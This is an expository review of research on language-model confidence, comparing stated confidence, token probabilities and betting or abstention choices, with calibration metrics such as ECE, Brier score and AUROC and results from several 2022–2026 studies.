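# Do Language Models' Stated Confidence, Token Probabilities and Bets Agree?

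## The three signals and how they are compared

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its wrong answers tend to sound as assured as its right ones, so people who rely on it want an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. That estimate is the model's confidence. Researchers can ask the model for it (stated confidence), read the probabilities the model computed while writing the answer (token probability), or infer it from what the model does when it can bet on its answer, withhold it or pass the question on (a choice signal).

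Nothing guarantees that these agree, since they come from different computations at different moments. Anyone who lets a model act alone on its confident answers and sends the rest to a person has to pick one of them, and a cut-off. The companies that build the models offer little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the public reports for nine model releases, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, and found none that said how well confidence matched accuracy. (They offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey.)

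### The probability of a word

Before generating each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j.

Multiple-choice questions make token probabilities easy to use. The experimenter lists the options under letters, ends the prompt where the answer letter belongs, and reads off the probability of each letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic. They stressed that the model has to see the options first, because otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability although they are the same answer.

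Free-form answers usually contain several tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer has 0.35. To remove this penalty on length, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. They point out that the result need not be a probability of being correct. It also depends on the text before the answer, and changing only that text reversed which signal looked better calibrated in 8 of their 20 settings.

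A token probability is primarily the probability of producing a word. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) showed this by giving GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about games of chance, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die or picking a Shakespeare play, and telling them to reply with only the result. Each prompt ran five times unchanged and five times with a cue like "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. Every reply was a possible outcome, but the token probabilities mostly did not match the true probabilities, and GPT-4.1's were furthest off in the simplest games. It answered "heads" on all ten coin flips with a token probability of about 1.0, although the true probability is 0.5. It answered "4" on all ten die rolls with a token probability of 0.96, or 0.924 when the prompt called the die fair, although the true probability is 0.167.

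Both models could state the correct odds in conversation. This is consistent with GPT-4.1's figure of 0.96, which accurately describes how likely the model is to write "4", not how likely a die is to land on 4. The study is small, and one of its results looks odd. DeepSeek-Chat's average probability for the rolled 4 was 0.3 under the plain prompt, yet it rolled a 4 in all five runs, which should happen in only about one in 400 sets of five runs at that probability. GPT-4.1's figures don't have this problem. The study also leaves open how token probabilities behave on questions with a correct answer, since a die roll has none for the model to know.

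On those questions, token probabilities can be expected to relate to accuracy, because pretraining pushes a model to give each continuation the probability with which it actually occurs. Where the text usually continues with the right answer, the probability that an answer comes next is close to the probability that it is correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest pretrained models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options. Later training can weaken this link. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that people prefer, concentrates probability on the rewarded behaviour, and the model they had trained this way looked badly overconfident until they corrected for it.

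Written reasoning also changes what the token probability measures. When a model answers question x directly, the probability of its answer a is P(a | x). When it first writes a reasoning trace r, the probability is P(a | x, r). The trace usually contains a conclusion by its last line, so writing the answer is close to copying it. Suppose a model works through one question ten times, concludes B in six runs and C in four, and writes its conclusion each time with probability 0.99. Every run looks nearly certain, even though the model answers B only 60% of the time.

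Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. They tested it in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They masked every exact mention of the answer in reasoning traces from Qwen3-VL-8B, kept the answer itself fixed, and recomputed its probability. They scored how well the probability sorted right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.14 with the full trace and 0.48 with the masked trace, compared with 0.50 for answers without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.21, so the mentions of the answer caused most of the drop. The control was less informative on mathematical questions, because random masking lowered the score considerably there, perhaps by removing steps that the solution needed.

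That experiment covers only image questions. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes the answer-token probabilities of text-based reasoning models as "heavily saturated". *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) puts the typical probability of a chosen token above 0.99 for language models in general. A value of 0.99 after a reasoning trace mostly reflects that the answer follows from the trace.

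### Self-checks, repeated samples, stated numbers and choices

Token probabilities can also be used to have a model grade its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model the question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of the letter A, which they called P(True). Welch and colleagues used "yes" and "no" and divided the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two, which excludes the probability assigned to other words. The number still comes from the output distribution, but it is now the probability of a verdict on the answer. In 2022 the method performed poorly without worked examples in the prompt, and P(True) stayed near 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration, and showing the model five of its own attempts helped on questions with short answers.

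Sample agreement can be measured without access to probabilities. The experimenter draws several answers to the same question (Welch and colleagues drew ten) and calculates the share that match the most common one, which would be 0.6 in the example of B and C above. This requires generating several full answers per question instead of one. Agreement also fails to reveal firm misconceptions, because a model that has one will give the same wrong answer every time.

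Stated confidence is the number or category a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Kim and Kang had models write a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 in a single reply. Kumaran asked for confidence in a separate step after the answer, either as one of ten labelled categories or as a number from 0 to 100. For many commercial models, outsiders can get stated confidence but not token probabilities, because the makers do not expose them.

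*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports evidence that a model's stated confidence is not just a readout of its token probability. Altering the internal activity at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer, had no detectable effect on the confidence it later stated, but the same alterations just after the answer had a substantial effect. These results fit the idea that the model evaluates its answer afresh after writing it, though a null result at one position cannot exclude every route from token probability to stated confidence.

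A choice signal comes from a decision that the model's confidence ought to affect. In Kumaran's study, models first answered and gave their confidence without any hint of what would follow. Each model later saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would send the user "I don't know". Other designs let the model defer to someone else or offer it a bet, where both the side it takes and the size of its stake give information about its confidence. A single choice to answer or abstain gives very little information, because it shows only whether the confidence is above or below a cut-off.

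### Calibration and discrimination

A signal is calibrated if, at each confidence level, the share of correct answers matches the confidence. For example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a calibrated signal may not show which individual answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

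The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin b out of N in all:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, while Kim and Kang use bins of equal width, so small differences between ECE values from different papers mean little.

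The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average of (p_i − y_i)², where p_i is the confidence in answer i and y_i is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The expected score is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability that the answer is correct, so the Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a signal separates correct answers from wrong ones.

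AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence, so squeezing all confidences into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 does not change it as long as the order stays the same.

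Here are three invented signals for the same 100 answers, 70 of them right. The ECE uses ten bins of equal width.

| Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on 60 answers (54 right), 0.4 on 40 answers (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 on every right answer, 0.98 on every wrong one | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The last signal's values are very inaccurate as probabilities, but they rank the answers perfectly, so a cut-off at 0.985 separates every right answer from every wrong one. Researchers disagree about whether such a signal is good. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard ranking as less useful in deployment than calibration. Welch and colleagues take ranking as their main measure, because a system that abstains below some cut-off only needs the right answers to score above the wrong ones. Ranking is enough for someone who can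 find the cut-off by trying different values on graded answers, but someone who has to derive it from how bad an error would be needs answers scored 0.98 to be right 98% of the time.

Inflated token probabilities are often repairable by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant T before the softmax. T comes from fitting on separate questions with known answers. A value above 1 flattens the distribution. If four options have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, then T = 2.5 brings the leading one down to about 0.68. That was the value Kadavath and colleagues used for their model trained on human feedback, and it largely repaired the calibration on three different sets of questions. Within a question the options keep their order, so the model's answer and its accuracy stay as they were. (Between questions with more than two options the order of the leading probabilities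 can shift a little, and AUROC with it.)

Kumaran scaled the token probabilities in this way but left the stated confidence unscaled. This doesn't bias the AUROC comparison, because rescaling the stated numbers without changing their order would leave their AUROC the same. It would make an ECE comparison unfair, because only the token probabilities were corrected using graded answers.

### Three separate questions

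Talk of "the model's confidence" conflates several questions, including whether a signal matches accuracy and whether two signals match each other. The measures above answer the first, but the second requires comparing the signals answer by answer. Equal calibration scores don't show that two signals agree. The first two signals in the table both have an ECE of zero, yet they differ by 0.2 or 0.3 on every one of the 100 answers.

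AUROC can also measure how well a signal predicts what the model does, with "answered" and "abstained" in place of "right" and "wrong". Kumaran defines the decision–truth gap as a signal's AUROC for predicting whether the model abstains, minus its AUROC for predicting whether the answer is correct. A positive gap can arise simply because the model follows its confidence, even when that confidence is calibrated. For example, if the model abstains whenever the second signal in the table is 0.4, that signal predicts abstention perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00) and correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, so the gap is 0.21. Determining what a gap means beyond this mechanical effect takes further analysis.

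Policy consistency is a stricter test of how closely a model's actions follow its confidence. It is the share of the model's choices that are best given its stated confidence and the payoffs.

### From a probability to an action

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, let a wrong one cost λ points, and let abstaining earn 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p · 1 − (1 − p) · λ

from answering. This is positive when p(1 + λ) > λ, that is, when

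p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. With no penalty it is 0, so guessing is always better than abstaining. The threshold rises to 0.50 with a penalty of 1, 0.75 with a penalty of 3, and 0.90 with a penalty of 9. An experimenter can vary the penalty to narrow down a model's confidence. A model that answers at a penalty of 3 and abstains at 9 has acted as if its confidence lay between 0.75 and 0.90.

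Suppose an answer has a token probability of 0.97 and a stated confidence of 0.80, and the penalty is 9. By the token probability, answering has an expected payoff of 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = +0.70. By the stated confidence, it is 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00. The threshold of 0.90 lies between the two signals, so the token probability favours answering and the stated confidence favours abstaining. At a penalty of 1 both would favour answering, and at a penalty of 99 both would favour abstaining. The signals favour different actions only for penalties between 4 and about 32, so a substantial disagreement between them can change the decision in one experiment and have no effect in another.

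Bets turn a probability into an amount. Suppose a contract costs m and pays 1 if the answer is correct. Someone who spends a fraction f of their capital on it ends up with 1 + f(1 − m)/m times that capital if the answer is correct, and 1 − f times if it is wrong. The Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who worked it out at Bell Labs in 1956, picks the fraction that makes capital grow fastest over many such bets. This amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth:

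p · log(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) · log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p(1 − m)(1 − f) = (1 − p)(m + f(1 − m)), which simplifies to

f = (p − m) / (1 − m).

If p is below m, the bettor takes the other side of the contract and stakes (m − p)/m.

At a price of 0.70, the token probability of 0.97 implies a stake of 0.27/0.30, or 90% of capital. The stated confidence of 0.80 implies 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Both signals favour the same side, but the difference in stake matters. If answers of this kind are right 80% of the time, repeatedly staking 33% makes capital grow by about 2.6% per bet in the long run. Repeatedly staking 90% shrinks it by about 18% per bet, even though each bet has a positive expected profit.

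### What a choice leaves open

These formulas can be run backwards to infer a belief from a bet. A stake of 90% at a price of 0.70 gives p = 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.97. The idea of inferring beliefs from bets goes back to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, who used it to give subjective probability a foundation. A well-known problem is that the inferred belief can be wrong if the bettor values money differently depending on the outcome. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a paralysed man whose wife thinks there is a 10% chance that he will recover within the year. She would value money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it would be worth three times as much to her then. She would pay up to 0.25 for a contract that pays 1 if he recovers, and an observer who took that price for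 her belief would be wrong by 15 percentage points.

The bet reflects both her belief and her values, and observing more such bets can't separate the two. To infer her belief, we have to assume something about her values, usually that money is worth the same to her whatever happens. Economists have long known that this assumption is awkward. Savage admitted this to Robert Aumann but kept the assumption because he had nothing better.

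The assumption is no safer for a language model. A cautious bettor who always stakes half the Kelly amount would stake 45% with a belief of 0.97, and the formula would return a belief of 0.835. A bettor who cares only about expected profit would stake everything at any belief above the price, so its stake would show only that p exceeds 0.70. Abstention is ambiguous in the same way, since a model that abstains at a penalty of 9 may have a confidence of 0.80 and act on the stated penalty, or have a confidence of 0.97 and act as if the penalty were 40. In Kumaran's experiment, where the instructions set no numerical penalty, four models that were right on 54% to 65% of one set of questions abstained on 9% to 72% of it. The choices alone cannot show how much of that spread comes from doubt and how much from caution.

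Whether belief and values need to be separated depends on the question. Someone who only wants to forecast a model's choices can leave them mixed together, a position that Tsakas attributes to some early theorists. Policy consistency is harder to interpret when they are mixed, because a low value can mean either that the model ignores its stated confidence or that it follows it but applies a different penalty. AUROC for predicting abstention is less affected, because an unknown cut-off doesn't change the order of the answers, as long as the cut-off is the same for every question. That is hard to assume in clinical choices, since missing one disease can do far more harm than missing another.

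## Stated confidence against token probabilities

Researchers began comparing stated confidence with token probabilities before they compared either with choices. Early studies tested which of the two came closer to the share of answers that were right, and paid much less attention to whether the two agreed on the same answer. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested before 2025, so those results are only of historical interest. The study designs still matter because later papers reuse them.

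### What later training does to token probabilities

The case for token probabilities rests largely on work by Kadavath and colleagues, who tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. The probabilities that the models assigned to lettered answer options matched accuracy better in larger models, and better still when the prompt contained five worked examples. They matched well even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. But replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration.

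P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it grades its own answer. This was a harder test because the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Even so, keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and code. Worked examples improved the calibration of P(True) more than its AUROC.

Nearly all of this work concerned models that had only been pretrained, whereas the models most people use have been further trained on human preferences. OpenAI found in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that this further training can worsen the calibration of token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reproduced the finding in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) with Meta's openly available Llama-2-70B, whose chat version was generally worse calibrated than the pretrained one.

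*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) suggests that the reason is the training loss. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers) use a proper loss, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, does not use one. The paper compared Mistral-7B with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and a version that had both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only three models from one family.

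The same paper found good calibration even in pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size. These results may be compatible because the paper measured the total probability of all answers with the same meaning, while Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability of an answer's letter. A small model may assign roughly the right probabilities to answers and still be bad at matching them to letters.

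Calibration also differed greatly between models from the same company. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but this comparison cannot establish that because the two models differ in more than size.

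### Asking for a number

Tian and colleagues asked five models for their confidence: GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, 1,000 from the science set SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The models wrote short free-form answers, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each one meant the same as the reference answer.

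In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. In a variant, they asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each and kept the guess with the highest probability. In other variants, the model gave the probability in a second turn, wrote out its reasoning first, or chose a phrase from a list ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The researchers converted these phrases to probabilities using either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy when it used each phrase on separate graded questions.

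Stated confidence was compared with agreement across ten sampled answers, because most of these models did not expose token probabilities. The ECE values below are averages over the five models.

| Questions | Agreement of ten samples | One guess with a number | Four guesses with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.106 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| SciQ | 0.228 | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.428 | 0.382 | 0.256 |

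Tian and colleagues report that stated confidence often reduced ECE by 50%. Asking for a single number was enough to achieve this on TriviaQA, where GPT-4's ECE fell even further, from 0.078 to 0.024. On the other two datasets, a single number helped little, and on SciQ it was worse than sample agreement for both Claude models. Most of the gain on those datasets came from asking for four guesses. Psychologists have similarly found that overconfident people do better when they have to consider alternatives. Reasoning before answering did not consistently help, and expressing confidence in phrases worked about as well as using numbers. Even with four guesses, the models remained badly calibrated on TruthfulQA.

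Sample agreement has an advantage over the probability of a single string because it counts different wordings of an answer together. But ten samples can only give multiples of 0.1, and if the true share is 0.8, the estimate is typically off by about 0.13. This noise was probably not the main problem, since Tian and colleagues tried twenty samples with GPT-3.5 and saw no meaningful improvement.

The results for the Claude models were also biased because the researchers kept the default setting, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.75 then comes up every time, so moderate confidence can look like certainty.

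Sampling also limits what temperature scaling can correct. Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to both signals, which is fairer than correcting only one. The average ECE was then about 0.10 for the single stated number and 0.20 for sample agreement, and the stated number had the lower ECE for every model on every question set. However, temperature scaling cannot change a unanimous sample. With T = 2, a nine-to-one split falls from 0.90 to 0.75, but ten out of ten stays at 1.00 because no other answer has any probability to scale up. Scaling would have lowered a token probability of 0.97 read from the logits. The experiment therefore shows that stated numbers were better calibrated than the agreement of ten samples, but not how they would have compared with logits. The researchers used samples even for Llama-2, whose logits were available.

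The advantage was also mostly in calibration. To measure how well each signal ranked the answers, Tian and colleagues dropped the least confident ones step by step and tracked the accuracy of the rest. This measure also depends on overall accuracy, so its values aren't comparable with AUROC. The single stated number did better than sample agreement in only 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, four of them on TruthfulQA. In Kumaran's later abstention experiments, stated confidence was the weaker signal for telling right answers from wrong ones.

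P(True) did worse here than in 2022. Figures for it were published only for GPT-3.5, where its ECE was higher than that of plain sample agreement on all three sets. The researchers also had to estimate P(True) from samples, and their prompt contained no worked examples. Kadavath and colleagues had also found that P(True) did poorly without worked examples.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), by Miao Xiong and colleagues, is usually cited against this optimistic result. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, cites it for the finding that stated confidence can be overconfident and sensitive to the prompt. Both findings can hold. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than sample agreement and still be far too high, as it was on TruthfulQA, and the difference between asking for one guess and asking for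 four is itself a large effect of the prompt.

### Agreement on single answers

In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) compared stated confidence with token probability for each answer. They gave six models multiple-choice questions and extracted the token probabilities at the point where the model chose its letter.

These probabilities need adjusting because a model can write the same choice as "B" or "b" and can also put probability on words that are not options. Kumar and colleagues took the probability of each option's most likely spelling, then divided the highest of these values by their sum. If a model gives 0.60 to "B", 0.05 to "b", 0.15 to "A" and the remaining 0.20 to words that are not options, the adjusted probability of B is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Spelling differences occurred in fewer than 3% of cases, so the division matters more than the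 choice of spelling.

To measure stated confidence, the researchers gave the model a second prompt containing the question, the options and its answer. The prompt attributed the answer to "a language model", to reduce any bias the model might have towards its own work, and asked how certain the model was of the answer. The model chose from six categories, which the researchers scored from 1.0 for "very certain" down to 0 for "very uncertain". They then compared stated confidence with token probabilities using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

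| Questions | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 with human feedback | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-3 | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| QASC | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| RiddleSense | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ARC | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

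The five question sets cover common sense, school science and riddles. Agreement rises steadily from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that human feedback contributed, but GPT-4 differs from its predecessors in many other ways. Its average of about 0.4 is only a moderate correlation. The values for Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, two small open models, are low partly because these models often didn't pick one of the six categories. The paper also describes every correlation in the table as significant at the 0.01 level. That is hard to accept for the 0.00, since a correlation that small would need more than 250,000 questions to reach significance.

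Some of the disagreements look reasonable. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "school" with an adjusted token probability of 0.99, then rated itself "not certain" (0.20). School is clearly the expected option, but nobody can know where an unspecified person met a friend. The two signals can both be sensible here because the token probability measures how likely the model is to choose "school", while the stated confidence can reflect how likely that answer is to be true. In another case, GPT-4 chose "teeth" as the place where a cavity would be a concern with a token probability of only 0.69, but rated itself "very certain".

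GPT-4, a single commercial model, had the strongest agreement of the six. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, 16 pretrained and 14 instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). Eight tasks had fixed answer options and at most 200 questions each. The models gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10 in the same reply. The researchers divided the score by ten and compared it with the probability of the chosen option, normalised over the options.

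The Pearson correlation between stated confidence and token probability, computed within each combination of model, task and prompt, averaged 0.135. At that correlation, a linear prediction of one from the other explains less than 2% of the variation. If anything, the prompts favoured agreement, because the researchers had chosen the example scores in them partly for the higher correlations they gave on three of the tasks.

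The correlation was much higher, at 0.48, when Zhang and colleagues first averaged each signal within each combination. Most of that comes from the difference between pretrained and instruction-tuned models, since instruction-tuned models tend to have both higher token probabilities and higher stated scores. Among pretrained models alone the correlation of averages was 0.26, and among instruction-tuned models it was practically zero. Someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer can't use the 0.48, because a correlation between averages is little evidence of how the signals relate on single answers.

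The average correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities on single answers was 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for pretrained ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The instruction-tuned models' stated scores were worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained models saw two solved examples and the instruction-tuned ones saw only a description of the format. Still, it shows that the two signals can agree more closely even as stated confidence matches accuracy less well.

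The correlation is weak partly because the two signals often vary little, which leaves them little room to vary together. Many models give nearly every answer an 8, 9 or 10, and larger instruction-tuned models also put token probabilities close to 1 on nearly everything. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, for example, the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22, and in the 14-billion-parameter pretrained versions the standard deviation of the stated scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points. A low correlation can therefore mean that both signals are high almost everywhere, rather than that one is high where the other is low.

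Across 363 combinations, stated confidence scores with more spread correlated more strongly with token probabilities, but were also further from them. These are associations, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that forcing a model to use more of the scale would improve agreement.

They also report higher agreement on easier tasks, but the trend was far from significant across all eight tasks. It became significant only in what they present as a sensitivity check, which left out the task of spotting the humorous misspelling of a band or film name.

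A more troubling result is that, in a test with three models, praise, insults and irrelevant remarks placed before the question all raised the average stated score and lowered its correlation with the token probability. Praise such as "You are a genius" raised the score from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.13. Telling the models to report a confidence that reflected their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. This would be expected if the models cannot read those probabilities when they write the number, but a failure to follow the instruction would produce the same result.

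For free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy in place of a single token probability. They sampled five answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, added up the probabilities within each group, and calculated how spread out the probability was across groups. High entropy means the probability is divided among different meanings, so they reversed the sign before correlating it with stated confidence. They did this for ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models. The average correlations were as follows.

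| Questions | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | −0.03 | 0.08 |

On trivia, instruction tuning was associated with better agreement in nine of the ten pairs. On CoQA there was hardly any agreement. The prompts could have lowered agreement on both, because they contained earlier answers with random confidence scores. A model might see a good answer followed by "Confidence: 0" and learn from the prompt that the number is meaningless.

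Verbal expressions of confidence match internal confidence no better than numerical scores do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) estimated the internal confidence that goes with each phrase models use to express doubt. Different phrases often went with similar internal confidence, and the value attached to a phrase shifted with the task and its difficulty. The ranking of the phrases was somewhat more stable across tasks. Larger models used the phrases more consistently but did not distinguish between them any better. A fixed table that translates "fairly certain" into 0.8, like the one Kumar and colleagues used, is therefore likely to be wrong in different ways for different tasks, though a rank correlation depends only on the order of the phrases.

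Stated confidence may still be useful. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and chose the most common one, which was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. However, the unweighted answers came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so some of the gain could come from a change in the answers. Zhang and colleagues also suggest flagging answers with high stated confidence and low token probability, which is sensible, but their experiments don't measure whether such answers are wrong more often than others.

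### Stated confidence against accuracy in newer models

Many users see only the stated number, so its accuracy matters whether or not it agrees with anything inside the model. The most careful recent test is *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). The study was preregistered, so the researchers committed to their main analyses in advance and had to list any departures from the plan. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek-R1. The results may not carry over to the models of 2026.

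On most question sets, the models wrote brief reasoning, then an answer, then a probability for that answer or for each option. On average, they stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. This gap varies considerably between question sets, as the averages for each set over all eleven models show.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
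| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (ready-made answers) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The overall figure depends on the mix of questions. If all six sets count equally, confidence is about 80% and accuracy 73%. With more reading comprehension and fewer logic puzzles, the same models would have appeared underconfident. On HaluEval, the models rated ready-made answers that the prompt presented as their own. About half of these answers were false, so the 52% accuracy reflects the share of correct answers in the test.

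Models were overconfident on the hardest exam questions and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. A loose link between confidence and accuracy is enough to produce it, because confidence then falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier.

Different exams differ in more than difficulty, however. For a cleaner test, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. A model learns the sex and current age of an American, guesses the age at which that person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The narrower the range, the harder the question, and everything else stays the same. The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess of k years and a range of r years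 either side, it is

p = Σ S_i · q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

where S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i and q_i is the chance that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. Each stated confidence thus has a known probability to match, instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

With a range of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a range of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the chance was 92.0%. The chance of being right therefore rose by 82 points, while stated confidence rose by only 46. Kadavath and colleagues had found no noticeable link between accuracy and calibration error across BIG Bench tasks. But they used token probabilities from pretrained models, and expected calibration error (ECE) does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

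LifeEval also distinguishes how accurate a model's answers are from how well the model judges their accuracy. Since nobody can foresee an individual death, even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average. Nearly all the models came close to that. Claude Haiku 3 was right 53.0% of the time but stated an average confidence of 79.8%, while GPT-4o was right 54.5% of the time and stated an average confidence of 59.8%.

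Michael and colleagues summarise the hard–easy effect by the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. The slope is 0 if a model's confidence fully adjusts for difficulty, and about 1 if its confidence never changes and its guesses are close to the best possible. Haiku 3's slope was 0.996, so its stated confidence barely changed with the width of the range. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five models that the study classes as reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence was also less coarse, with 61% of values being multiples of five percentage points, compared with 91% for the chat models.

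Memorization could explain part of this advantage, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the written reasoning for signs that a model had recalled specific table values. It found strong evidence of recall in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. On answers without signs of recall, these two Claude models still had slopes of 0.18 and 0.26, far below GPT-4o's 0.60. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, although Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models compared.

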